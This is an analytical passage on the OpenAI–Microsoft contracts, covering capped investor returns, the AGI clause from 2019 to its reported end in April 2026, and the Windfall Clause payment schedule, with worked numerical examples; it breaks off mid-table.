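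OpenAI's finances at the time support him. Its documents projected just under $30 million in revenue for 2022 against expenses of about $545 million, Kahn reported. OpenAI hoped for revenue of $200 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024. The claims were 275 times the revenue it hoped for in 2024, and OpenAI would have had to pay them out of profit. Around the same time, investors were discussing a sale of employee stakes that valued OpenAI at about $29 billion, roughly a tenth of the claims. Buyers at that price evidently thought full payment was unlikely or a long way off.

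Still, the risk differed between rounds. When Microsoft committed the $10 billion, ChatGPT had already attracted more than a million users in five days, and Microsoft accepted 6x for that money after getting 20x in 2019. Two people told Fortune for its 23 January article that much of the investment would be provided as computing on Microsoft's own cloud. If that computing cost Microsoft less than it charged OpenAI, Microsoft spent less than $10 billion, and its possible return was a higher multiple of what it spent. But Nadella described giving up other uses of those computers as one of the main costs of the deal, and that cost may have been large because chips were scarce.

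His reply justifies a high limit better than a rising one. An investor who could lose everything has reason to demand several times their money if things go well. But by January 2025 Microsoft had taken most of the risk, and the increase would have paid it for waiting, on top of a multiple that already covered the chance of failure. His reply also doesn't address the position of the nonprofit, which could also have ended up with nothing and was behind Microsoft in the payment order.

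ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman* (2026) reported before the trial that the defence had its own experts on charities, Daniel Hemel, Peter Frumkin and John Coates, and had put some of them forward to rebut Schizer. The jury did not have to choose between the two sides' experts, because it found that the suit was filed too late.

### The outcomes in which the nonprofit would have been rich

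The terms worked well for the public if OpenAI earned an enormous fortune quickly. In the $500-task example, a developer with no competitors made $3.95 trillion a year. It could have paid off the $275 billion in less than a month, and one of three comfortable rivals could have done so in eleven weeks. The nonprofit would then have owned all later profits, so the order of the first few payments would have mattered little.

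Suppose instead that OpenAI had become a highly successful company of the ordinary kind and started paying out $20 billion a year in January 2025, a profit few companies in the world can match. If every unpaid claim grew by 20 percent a year, the balance would have risen faster than OpenAI could pay it, and the nonprofit would never have reached its residual. If only Microsoft's $60 billion claim grew, the nonprofit would still have waited well over a decade. The developer in the price war, with $2.5 billion a year, could not have covered even the annual increase in Microsoft's claim.

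OpenAI's valuation had reached $852 billion by the time of the trial. If it had been able to pay out that entire sum under the 2023 terms, after the increases of January 2025 and January 2026, the nonprofit would have received between $465 billion and $557 billion, depending on which claims grew. These figures overstate the nonprofit's prospects because investors who arrived after 2023 would also have had claims, and because the buyers who set the 2026 price were paying for ordinary shares, which had replaced the capped claims the previous October. Even so, a residual for the nonprofit was no longer a remote possibility by then. With the claims still at a few hundred billion dollars, most of any further increase in OpenAI's value would have belonged to the nonprofit.

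## The AGI clause in the Microsoft contracts, 2019 to 2023

The limits on Microsoft's returns grew with each investment. Microsoft also signed a joint development agreement each time, according to Ithildin, which gave the companies a chance to revise the AGI clause in 2021 and 2023.

### The 2019 contract

In July 2019 OpenAI named Microsoft as its preferred partner for bringing its pre-AGI technologies to market. Brockman said in Kahn's article on the deal that OpenAI could license its work but did not have to. On that description, Microsoft had bought a favored position if OpenAI chose to license.

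According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract borrowed the Charter's definition of AGI but used the phrase "a highly autonomous system" where the Charter has "systems". The difference could have mattered in court. If several specialised programs together outperformed people at most paid work but no single one did, Microsoft could have argued that they were not AGI under the contract. The definition also covers paid work of every kind, including nursing, building and cooking, so it is unclear whether a system that worked only through a computer could have met it.

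OpenAI's web page on its corporate structure, quoted in Fortune (2024), stated that "the board determines when we've attained AGI" and that an AGI system "is excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". A decision by the nonprofit's board that OpenAI had attained AGI would therefore have ended Microsoft's rights to the AGI system but not its rights to older technology.

The page mentions no appeal, and the reporting on the 2019 contract describes no procedure for Microsoft to contest the board's finding. Microsoft could presumably still have sued for breach of contract and argued that the system did not fit the definition. It would have had to persuade a judge to overrule OpenAI's board on a technical question about OpenAI's own product.

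Over the next four years, Microsoft gained many more rights that a declaration of AGI could take away. In 2020 it obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained on the first supercomputer the two companies built together. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the Musk trial, Nadella testified that the three deals let Microsoft use OpenAI's know-how and sell products based on its models, while OpenAI kept the right to sell its own. He said Microsoft could also place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI and take part in "major decisions" that affected its sales of the technology.

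### Sufficient AGI and the $100 billion test

The agreement of January 2023 made the clause harder for OpenAI to use. Under the reported terms, OpenAI's board first had to find that the company had built AGI as its Charter defines it. OpenAI then had to find that this was "sufficient AGI", meaning that it could generate the profits owed to the early investors, which the investor documents put at about $100 billion. OpenAI did not need to have earned those profits already. Microsoft could question the finding of sufficient AGI but could not unreasonably dispute it, so a court might have had to decide whether an objection was reasonable.

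The test was probably meant to protect investors. Microsoft was about to put in another $10 billion, and without the test the board could have cut it off by declaring that an impressive system was AGI, even if it was too expensive to run at a profit. The redemption amounts also fit this explanation. Leaving out the employees' $150 billion, Microsoft's $92 billion and the five early investors' $13.3 billion (if all had the 100x multiple) add up to $105.3 billion, which is close to the reported figure.

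OpenAI's page on its structure did not mention the extra test. The version Fortune quoted in July 2024, eighteen months after the agreement, described only the board's decision. Readers would have thought the board had more power over Microsoft than it did.

The test also made the clause depend on OpenAI's own profits, and so on the assumption that AI developers would capture a large part of the value they created. In the earlier example of the $500 task, the lone developer would earn $100 billion in about nine days, each of the three comfortable rivals would take four weeks, and the developer in the price war would take 40 years. The 2019 definition would have treated them all alike. Under the 2023 version, the developer in the price war would have had a much weaker case for having reached AGI, even if its system did most of the world's paid work.

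But a company does not need AGI to earn $100 billion. Apple would have earned that in two years at its 2018 rate of profit, about $60 billion a year. The reports of the agreement give no time limit for earning the money, so OpenAI could have cited its valuation, about $500 billion in October 2025 by Ithildin's account, as evidence that it could earn that much. People who valued it that highly must have expected its profits to exceed $100 billion eventually. Microsoft could have replied that the valuation depended on models nobody had built yet, while the contract's test was what an existing system could earn. By then, the board's finding of AGI was probably the more demanding of the two tests.

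### Whether Microsoft kept anything after AGI

Accounts of the 2023 terms disagree on whether Microsoft would have kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2030 if AGI came first. Most of the evidence suggests it would not have. The Information reported that Microsoft had access through 2030 and risked losing it only if OpenAI's board decided that its AI had become able to outsmart people. So the licence would run out in 2030 if nobody declared AGI first.

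The companies' own statements support this. OpenAI's page on its structure said the licences excluded AGI, and Fortune quoted it well after the 2023 deal. When the terms changed in October 2025, Microsoft announced that its rights to models and products had been extended through 2032 and "now" included models built after AGI, which suggests it did not have those rights before. *Openai microsoft renegotiate contract*, a news item from April 2026, also says that Microsoft would have lost its rights at AGI under the earlier contract, and Piedmont Exedra's report from the trial says that the 2025 restructuring added the post-AGI rights.

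Both versions may be partly true, because the exclusion applied to AGI itself. Microsoft could probably have kept using OpenAI's older models until 2030. Those models would have lost much of their value once OpenAI was selling something far better, but Microsoft would not have had to withdraw its existing products immediately.

### The limits on Microsoft's own AGI work

The 2023 agreement also restricted Microsoft's own pursuit of AGI. Some reports describe a complete ban, while others, including one in Wired in June 2025, describe a ban on building AGI with OpenAI's intellectual property.

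The October 2025 announcement suggests that the old ban covered all of Microsoft's work on AGI. It presents Microsoft's right to pursue AGI, alone or with other companies, as new. A separate provision lets Microsoft use OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before AGI is declared, within limits on computing power. If the old ban had covered only work based on that property, Microsoft would not have needed the general permission as well. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, said in November 2025 that the old contract had kept the company from pursuing AGI on its own. Field (2025), in *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, likewise described Microsoft as a new entrant in the race.

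OpenAI had a practical reason to want a broad ban. Microsoft had OpenAI's know-how, its own staff inside the company, and the computers on which OpenAI trained its models. If OpenAI had cut Microsoft off just before reaching AGI, Microsoft might have been able to build it itself. A narrower ban would have led to repeated disputes about which of Microsoft's ideas had come from OpenAI.

The ban made the clause riskier for Microsoft. A company that could lose its main supplier would normally develop a substitute, but the contract limited how far Microsoft could go in doing so. Nadella testified that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire reported. He wanted Microsoft to have access to what the partnership produced and to keep building its own capabilities.

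### A trade between different beliefs

Microsoft may have accepted these terms because it thought AGI was less likely to arrive during the contract than OpenAI did. Suppose that losing access to AGI would mean a loss of 100 units for Microsoft, and that Microsoft sees a 2 percent chance of this happening during the contract. Its expected loss from the clause is then 2. If OpenAI would gain 100 from keeping AGI to itself and sees a 30 percent chance of that, the clause is worth 30 to OpenAI.

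Any price between 2 and 30 then looks good to both sides. If OpenAI makes concessions worth 10 elsewhere in the contract, Microsoft believes it has gained 8 and OpenAI believes it has gained 20. More generally, there is room for a deal whenever

p × G > q × L

where p is OpenAI's estimate of the chance of AGI, G is what OpenAI gains from the clause if AGI arrives, q is Microsoft's estimate of the chance and L is what Microsoft loses.

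Evidence from the time shows that Microsoft's q was low. In January 2018 Nadella told colleagues that Musk, from what he was telling people, felt OpenAI was on the verge of big AGI breakthroughs. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, replied that he was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI", according to emails reported by PC Gamer. He could not see what Microsoft would get from spending more on OpenAI. The Information later reported that Microsoft executives had few reservations about the AGI provision in 2019 because people in the industry considered AGI a fantasy.

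Scott had changed his mind about OpenAI by June 2019, but for other reasons. In a confidential memo, which GeekWire described from the trial, he and Amy Hood asked Microsoft's board to approve the $1 billion. Scott warned that Google had used its own AI infrastructure to pull ahead and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" its results. He wanted a customer that would push Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, hard enough to show what Microsoft needed to build. He made a similar case that month in an email to Nadella and Bill Gates. He was interested in the scale of ambition at OpenAI and Google's two AI laboratories, which was shaping everything from data centres to chips and networks. Nadella replied, in the exchange published as Nadella and Scott's *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019), that this explained "why I want us to do this". Microsoft would get these benefits long before AGI,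 so the clause did not threaten them.

The companies' public statements in July 2019 differed in the same way, with Altman speaking of AGI and Nadella of AI (AI Business, 2019). Altman called the creation of AGI "the most important technological development in human history". Nadella talked about bringing AI to everyone while keeping safety "front and centre".

Altman's words support only part of the explanation. They show that he expected an enormous gain from AGI, a large G, but not how likely he thought AGI was. OpenAI could have wanted the clause even if it thought AGI quite unlikely, because it had promised donors, staff and the public that no company would own AGI. A licence without an exception would have broken that promise on the day of signing. Under the formula, even if both sides had agreed on a 2 percent chance, OpenAI would have insisted on the clause if it valued control of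 AGI more highly than Microsoft valued access.

Nadella's testimony might seem to count against the explanation, because a company with a "massive dependency" on OpenAI had a lot to lose. He was speaking years later, as a witness for a defendant that wanted to emphasise the risks it had taken. But he had worried about it at the time. In an email of April 2022, while Microsoft was preparing to invest a further $10 billion, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. (IBM had bought the operating system for its personal computer from Microsoft, which ended up with the better business.)

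If L was large, Microsoft must have been willing to sign in 2019 because q was low. The 2023 revision fits this well. By then Microsoft was risking far more money and had seen what GPT-3 could do, and it got a version of the clause with a profit test and a right to dispute the result. But it accepted the clause, so it probably still thought AGI was unlikely or far off.

### Who would judge whether AGI had arrived

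The clause, like the profit-sharing promise in the earlier example, could become far more expensive without any change in its wording. The table shows its expected cost to Microsoft for different estimates of the chance of AGI, first with access worth 100, as in 2019, and then with access worth 1,000.

| Microsoft's estimate of the chance of AGI during the contract | Cost if access is worth 100 | Cost if access is worth 1,000 |
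|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 20 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 |
| 30% | 30 | 300 |

If a company moved from the top left of the table to the bottom right, a term that had once cost it little would cost 150 times as much. Microsoft probably moved some distance in that direction. It built Copilot, its line of AI assistants, on OpenAI's models. The Information put Microsoft's revenue connected with OpenAI at more than $30 billion for 2023 to 2025, counting server rentals, Copilot sales and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. Michael Wetter, who works on Microsoft's corporate deals, testified that the company's total spending connected with OpenAI would exceed $100 billion by June 2026.

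The same change gave OpenAI a stronger reason to declare AGI, and OpenAI's own board would judge whether it had arrived. This conflict of interest was harmless when AGI seemed decades away. The voting limits on directors who held a stake did not remove it, because even an honest director loyal only to the nonprofit would have had a financial reason to find that AGI had arrived. If OpenAI could sell AGI without sharing it with Microsoft, its profits would probably be higher, leaving a larger residual for the nonprofit.

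The Charter's definition was vague enough that a board could have reached that finding by choosing the tests on which its systems did best. In a February 2025 podcast, Nadella dismissed the idea of a company awarding itself an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking", The Decoder reported. He may well have believed this, but he was also chief executive of the company that would lose most from such a declaration.

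OpenAI also had reason to avoid declaring AGI. It depended on Microsoft for computing power, and Microsoft would have been harder to work with after losing its most valuable licence. The board might therefore have delayed a declaration even after OpenAI had built AGI, which would have defeated the clause's public purpose of keeping such a system out of commercial hands.

The board's practical independence was also in doubt after November 2023, when it fired Altman by a vote of 4 to 0. Microsoft offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, and hundreds of them said they would leave. The board reinstated Altman five days after firing him. Ilya Sutskever, a founder who voted on both the firing and the reinstatement, testified that he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

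During those days Altman and others at OpenAI asked Nadella about possible new directors. According to GeekWire, he objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon board member, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board. Nadella testified that OpenAI could have ignored his advice. Still, Microsoft had been consulted on who would sit on the board that could end its rights under the contract. After most of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave for Microsoft, the board would have thought hard before ending those rights.

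### The dispute of 2025

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to replace its capped returns with ordinary shares and needed Microsoft's consent. Wetter testified that Microsoft had at one point supplied 98 percent of the capital in OpenAI's for-profit company, that it had effective approval rights over major transactions, and that it had never refused a request. But GeekWire's review of the court filings shows that these rights gave Microsoft leverage in the talks, when it wanted to keep its access to OpenAI's technology after AGI.

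OpenAI's leverage was the AGI clause. Using it would have been risky, since Microsoft could have disputed that AGI had been reached and blocked the restructuring. Threatening to use it was more useful, because that made Microsoft's future access uncertain during the negotiations. Both sides signalled that they had alternatives. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour. The Financial Times reported that Microsoft was prepared to abandon the talks and rely on its existing contract.

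The same month, Wired reported on an unpublished OpenAI paper, *Five Levels of General AI Capabilities*, which set out stages for classifying AI systems and had caused an argument inside the company late in 2024. OpenAI had already shown its staff a five-step scale in July 2024, running from chatbots through reasoners, agents and innovators to systems able to do the work of a whole organisation, and told them it was on the verge of the second step. Wired's sources thought the paper's specific claims could make it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI later, and some said the relationship with Microsoft was one reason OpenAI had not published it. OpenAI denied holding it back for that reason and called it an early attempt at terminology, not a scientific paper.

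Whatever OpenAI's real motive, such a paper would matter to a lawyer because a detailed public scale would have made a sudden declaration of AGI harder to defend. If OpenAI had published a scale that put its best systems at the first or second level, and its board had declared AGI a year later, Microsoft could have quoted the paper to show that the declaration was unreasonable. With only the Charter's sentence to go by, the board had more freedom to declare AGI, and Microsoft had more freedom to dispute the decision. Fortune noted in 2024 that the five steps did not stop OpenAI from suddenly announcing a leap to AGI, since it could keep its progress to itself until then.

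OpenAI was meanwhile moving away from the idea that AGI would arrive at a single moment. In a March 2025 post quoted by The Decoder, it said it had once expected a sudden change from toy problems to world-changing systems, but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. That is a sensible description of how the technology developed, but it fits badly with a contract that let the board end a partner's rights by a decision on a single day. If progress is gradual, the board could have made that decision in almost any of several years.

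Altman said in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term". Two months later OpenAI and Microsoft signed a deal that relied on the term, which The Decoder found ironic. Like Nadella's remark, Altman's is hard to interpret because billions of dollars depended on the term by then. He may simply have thought the word was vague, but his remark also reassured a partner whose consent he needed. Neither man's statement shows how likely he thought AGI was.

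Under the agreement of October 2025, OpenAI got the restructuring it wanted, and Microsoft secured rights to models built after AGI and the freedom to pursue AGI itself. OpenAI's board could no longer decide without an independent panel whether AGI had arrived.

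## The expert panel of October 2025 and the end of the AGI clause in April 2026

The agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft announced on 28 October 2025 kept the AGI clause, but Microsoft would lose much less under it, because its licence now covered models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

### What a declaration would still have changed

The table compares Microsoft's position before and after a declaration of AGI that the expert panel had confirmed. Most of it comes from Microsoft and OpenAI's joint announcement. The 2030 limits on exclusivity and the revenue share come from the transcript of a call with investors the next day (Microsoft, 2025).

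| | Before a verified declaration | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Exclusive through 2030 at the latest | Continues through 2032, including models built after AGI, but not exclusive |
| Access to confidential research methods | Through 2030 at the latest | Ends |
| Sale of OpenAI's models to software developers | Only through Azure, through 2030 at the latest | Any cloud |
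| Revenue share | OpenAI pays Microsoft a fixed percentage, through 2030 at the latest | Ends, though OpenAI may still be paying off earlier amounts |
| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Allowed, with limits on computing power if it uses OpenAI's property | Allowed, with no limits announced |

Nadella told investors that the revenue share and the exclusive rights would continue "until AGI or through 2030". A declaration of AGI could therefore only end them sooner. If the panel had confirmed AGI at the end of 2028, Microsoft would have lost two years of payments from OpenAI and two years of exclusive rights.

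Research was the exception, because an AGI declaration could have deprived Microsoft of something it could not buy elsewhere. The agreement counted as research both the confidential methods OpenAI used to develop its systems and any models meant only for internal use. If OpenAI had built AGI and used it only internally, Microsoft's licence might not have covered it. Microsoft kept its rights to the architecture and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of other models. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, read the terms more strictly, as denying Microsoft the weights of research models even before AGI.

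The announcement was inconsistent about what would end each term. The revenue share and research rights lasted until the panel "verifies" AGI, the exclusive rights "until" AGI, and the limits on computing power until AGI was "declared". Taken literally, this wording means a declaration would have lifted those limits even if the panel later rejected it. The contract may have been more precise, and the limits were in any case well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

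In exchange for these terms, Microsoft mainly gave up control over where OpenAI bought computing and sold its products. It lost its right of first refusal as OpenAI's computing supplier and let OpenAI develop some products with other companies. It also supported the restructuring, on which OpenAI's investors had made part of their funding conditional. Besides the longer licence, Microsoft received about 27 percent of the new company and OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Zeus Kerravala, a technology analyst, told Nolan that giving up cloud exclusivity was a "major concession" but that Microsoft gained more than it gave up. He noted that Microsoft had already been struggling to supply all the computing OpenAI wanted.

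### How the panel was supposed to work

If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would decide whether to confirm the declaration. Nolan called this a win for Microsoft, which had reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely based on one impressive model.

The companies published almost nothing else about the panel. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* noted a week later that they had named no members and set no public criteria. They also did not announce a deadline for the experts' decision, what access the experts would have to OpenAI's systems, or any right of appeal. They do not appear to have appointed anyone in the six months before the clause ended. Altman and Nadella discussed the deal in a joint podcast but showed no shared definition of AGI or timeline for it, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set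 their own rules for AGI*.

The panel protected Microsoft against a premature declaration of AGI, but it could not prevent a late one. Under the announced terms, only OpenAI could start the process, so if it had built AGI and kept quiet, the experts would have had nothing to verify. Microsoft would have had no reason to complain, since it kept its exclusive rights and revenue share as long as nobody declared AGI. The public could not raise the question.

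If OpenAI had declared AGI, the experts would have had to decide how to measure whether a system met the Charter's definition. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, of whom 30 work at computers and earn $100,000 each and 70 do physical work and earn $40,000 each. An AI system that outperforms people at all the computer work and none of the physical work covers 30 percent of the jobs but 52 percent of the wages. It is AGI if "most" refers to wages but not if it refers to jobs. If the system outperforms people at only four-fifths of the computer work, it covers 41 percent of the wages and is not AGI by either measure.

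AI also creates a measurement problem by lowering the price of the work it does. In the earlier example, professionals did 10 billion tasks a year at $500 each, for a total of $5 trillion. Once a price war had cut the price to $6, the same tasks would be worth $60 billion. A panel that valued work at current prices could conclude that AI did little economically valuable work because AI had made that work cheap. To avoid this, the panel would have needed to use prices from an earlier year, and the choice of year could have decided the result.

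The experts would also have had to decide whether to compare the system with a typical worker or a very good one, and how long it had to work without help to count as "highly autonomous". If the 2023 test of sufficient AGI was still in the contract, they might also have had to forecast OpenAI's profits. The companies did not say in October whether the test remained.

### February 2026: the same definition, and a deal with Amazon

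On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced that Amazon would invest up to $50 billion in it. OpenAI also agreed to buy far more computing from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the main rival of Microsoft's Azure. In a joint statement with OpenAI the same day, Microsoft stressed that its terms with OpenAI had not changed, including the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it. Microsoft also kept its share of OpenAI's revenue from partnerships with other cloud providers, so it would earn money from OpenAI's sales through Amazon.

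AGI may have had a role in the Amazon deal too. Two days earlier, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) had reported, citing The Information, that $35 billion of the money could depend on a stock listing or an AGI milestone. Amazon's filings, which GeekWire examined, confirm that Amazon must invest the $35 billion if OpenAI files to go public. The alternative trigger is a milestone that is redacted in the published version. The commitment expires at the end of 2028.

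Altman told CNBC (2026), "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a signal that the hidden milestone was something other than AGI. His words don't quite establish that, because a deal could continue after AGI and still include a payment triggered by it. They are better evidence that OpenAI no longer wanted clauses like the one in its Microsoft contract, two months before that clause ended.

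The February arrangements also depended on a technical distinction between "stateless" and "stateful" services. Azure remained the only host for stateless requests to OpenAI's models, in which a program sends a request, gets an answer and the connection ends. Amazon and OpenAI were building a stateful service, which keeps a memory of earlier work. According to The Information, as cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, Microsoft was concerned that OpenAI's plan to sell on AWS could violate the Azure contract. Altman and Nadella then personally negotiated new terms over several weeks.

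### The amendment of 27 April 2026

Under the amended agreement, Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 but lost its exclusivity. OpenAI could sell everything it made on any cloud, although its products would normally appear on Azure first. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a 20 percent share of what it earned by selling OpenAI's models through Azure. OpenAI would continue to pay Microsoft at the same percentage through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap.

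Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) also gives that percentage as 20. OpenAI did not publish the cap. Two weeks later, Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue sharing at $38 billion* (2026) attributed the $38 billion figure to The Information, which got it from one person with knowledge of the arrangement. Other outlets repeated the number from the same report, so it has only one source.

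The April announcement does not mention AGI. Willison, Ars Technica and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, all inferred the end of the clause from the announcement's wording on technology progress. The inference is sound for most of the clause. After October 2025, a declaration of AGI could still end Microsoft's exclusive licence, Azure's exclusive right to host requests from developers, the revenue share and access to research methods. The amendment ended both kinds of exclusivity at once and gave the revenue share a fixed end date.

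Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods is less clear. The announcement mentions a licence only for "models and products", so the October rule that verified AGI would end this access before 2030 may still apply. Nadella told investors on 29 April that Microsoft had "all the IP rights" through 2032 (call transcript, Microsoft, 2026), but he was speaking too loosely to settle the point.

### What each side gained from certainty

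Amy Hood told investors on the same call that the predictability of the revenue share through 2030 was "a real positive". Microsoft also no longer had to pay OpenAI for selling its models. OpenAI could now sell on any cloud, and the amount it owed Microsoft was capped, but reaching AGI would no longer end its payments.

Whether that was a good exchange for OpenAI depends on its revenue. The table assumes that OpenAI's revenue is the same in each year from 2027 to 2030, that it pays Microsoft 20 percent of that revenue, and that the reported $38 billion cap counts only those four years. If earlier payments count too, OpenAI would owe less under the cap than the table shows. The first row uses the developer in the price war from the $500 example, and the last row uses the lone developer.

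| OpenAI's revenue per year | Owed with no AGI and no cap | Owed if the panel confirms AGI at the end of 2028 | Owed with the $38 billion cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | $12 billion | $6 billion | $12 billion |
| $60 billion | $48 billion | $24 billion | $38 billion |
| $150 billion | $120 billion | $60 billion | $38 billion |
| $4 trillion | $3.2 trillion | $1.6 trillion | $38 billion |

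Above about $95 billion in annual revenue, the cap saves OpenAI more than a confirmed AGI declaration at the end of 2028 would have. The lone developer would reach the cap in about two and a half weeks. A limit in dollars therefore protects OpenAI better in the case the AGI clause was written for, an enormous fortune, and nobody has to define AGI to apply it.

The price war is the case in which OpenAI is worse off without the clause. A developer with $15 billion of revenue and $2.5 billion of profit would owe Microsoft $3 billion a year, more than its whole profit, because the payment is based on revenue. Under the October terms, it could have ended the payments by building AGI and persuading the panel that it had done so. Under the April terms, it would have to pay until the end of 2030, however good its technology becomes.

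The revenue share was already a modest part of what Microsoft earned from OpenAI. Microsoft took in $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, almost two-thirds of what the cap allows in total, according to its annual report as cited in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). That figure includes the revenue share, but most of it is presumably payment for computing. Microsoft had good reason to want OpenAI to grow, even on other companies' clouds.

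### Why the companies dropped it

OpenAI's wish to sell through every cloud best explains the timing. The Amazon deal came in February, the dispute over AWS followed, and the amendment arrived in April. According to the news item *Now that OpenAI's Microsoft exclusivity is over, it has a new deal*, OpenAI announced the next day that it was bringing its latest models to AWS. Once Microsoft had given up its exclusive rights, a declaration of AGI could end little except the revenue share, so a guaranteed payment through 2030 was a natural thing for Microsoft to ask for in exchange.

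Microsoft also needed exclusivity less than before. Its AI platform offered Anthropic's models alongside OpenAI's, and Nadella said on the April call that more than 10,000 customers had used more than one model on the platform. David Berry, an analyst quoted by Foley, thought Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI. His colleague Wes Miller suggested that the change might also distract regulators worried about Microsoft locking customers in. In June, Sweezy's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (2026) described Microsoft building its own advanced models.

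A planned stock listing explains the cap better than the end of the clause. The Information reported that the cap could help OpenAI's pitch to investors and that some executives thought a listing could come as early as the end of 2026. A company about to sell shares has an interest in limiting a payment that takes a fifth of its revenue. But new shareholders would also have benefited from a right to end that payment early, even if they found the right hard to value. OpenAI was still raising private money at the end of October 2026, when Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had lowered its target by $10 billion. AI shares were falling by then, so the private fundraising is weak evidence of what the executives had planned in April.

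The vagueness of AGI made the clause easier to give up. Altman told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", and a few days later called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", according to *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. A contract can't work if one party's chief executive can announce its trigger and take that back in the same week. But the definition had been just as vague since 2019, and both companies had reaffirmed it in February, so its vagueness can explain why neither fought to keep the clause but not why they dropped it in April.

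The two companies may also have changed their minds about AGI. Altman told Forbes that reaching it would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", which fits the gradual view OpenAI had adopted by 2025. The clause made sense for both sides as long as OpenAI expected to gain more from it than Microsoft expected to lose. By April 2026 OpenAI had much less to gain, because the October agreement had already given Microsoft rights to models built after AGI. That would have made the clause worth trading away even if neither company had revised its estimate of when AGI would arrive.

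The trade is consistent with OpenAI expecting AGI within two years. Giving up the exit would seem to be a loss for a company with that expectation, but if the company also expected revenue above $95 billion a year, it would have preferred the cap.

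## The Windfall Clause

OpenAI and Microsoft could drop the AGI clause because nobody outside the two companies had a say in it. Under the Windfall Clause, an AI firm would sign a contract with an outside "distributor", an organisation that exists to spend money for the benefit of humanity, and would owe it part of any windfall profits. A firm that later changed its mind would need the distributor or a court to release it.

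The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the idea, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Windfall Clause*. O'Keefe and colleagues worked it out in detail and wanted firms to sign before any firm had a serious prospect of a windfall. They were not very confident that firms should adopt it, and thought public discussion of its flaws would be valuable in itself.

### What a signatory would owe

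The researchers set six criteria for the payment schedule, which they called the windfall function. Anyone should be able to check whether a firm has paid what it owes. The amount should depend on the size of the world economy, because a profit that is extraordinary today might be ordinary after decades of growth. The payments should be large enough to help with the problems that motivated the pledge, such as mass unemployment. Small payments should begin well before the windfall, to give both sides practice and make it harder for the firm to argue later that it never meant the promise seriously. A firm that earns more should always keep more after paying. Signing should not leave a firm unable to compete with rivals that have not signed.

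To show that one schedule could roughly meet all six, they sketched a set of bands like those of an income tax, with each rate applying only to the profit inside its band. The last column assumes a GWP of $120 trillion, about its size today.

| Annual profit as a share of GWP | Rate on profit in the band | The band in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Up to $120 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion |
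| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Above $12 trillion |

Profit here means profit before tax, summed across the firm and its subsidiaries. The 1 percent rate is about what a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity, and the 20 percent rate is slightly below the average corporate tax rate worldwide. No firm is likely to reach the top band, since one with a 20 percent profit margin would need revenue equal to half of GWP.

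The researchers worked through the case of a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they assumed a GWP of $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars):

1. The firm owes nothing on profit up to 0.1 percent of GWP, which is $268 billion.
2. The next band ends at 1 percent of GWP, or $2.68 trillion, so it contains $2.412 trillion of profit. At 1 percent, the firm owes $24.12 billion on it.
3. The remaining $2.32 trillion falls in the 20 percent band, and the firm owes $464 billion on it.

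The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10 percent of the firm's profit.

The promise would have cost far less on the day of signing. The researchers supposed that a firm in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of earning such profits by 2060, and that it would then owe $488.12 billion a year forever. They took 10 percent off for each year of waiting, which reduced the value of the payments to $64.9 billion in 2019. Multiplying by the 1 percent chance gives an expected cost of about $649 million. The more usual method of dividing by 1.1 for each year takes off slightly less and gives about $1.08 billion.

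*The Windfall Clause* compares its figure for the pledge's total cost with the $414 million (in 2010 dollars) that the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away that year. This makes the pledge look more expensive than it is, because it compares a cost for all time with one year's donations. Even the higher figure of $1.08 billion is equivalent to only about $100 million a year.

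*The Windfall Clause* argues that a pledge can be worth a lot to the public while costing the firm little, partly because shareholders and the public should discount the future at different rates. A payment of $488 billion in 2060 was worth about $10 billion in 2019 at a discount rate of 10 percent a year, but about $217 billion at 2 percent.

At today's GWP, the schedule gives the following payments. Three of the rows use the developers from the $500-task example.

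| Annual profit | Payment | Payment as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|
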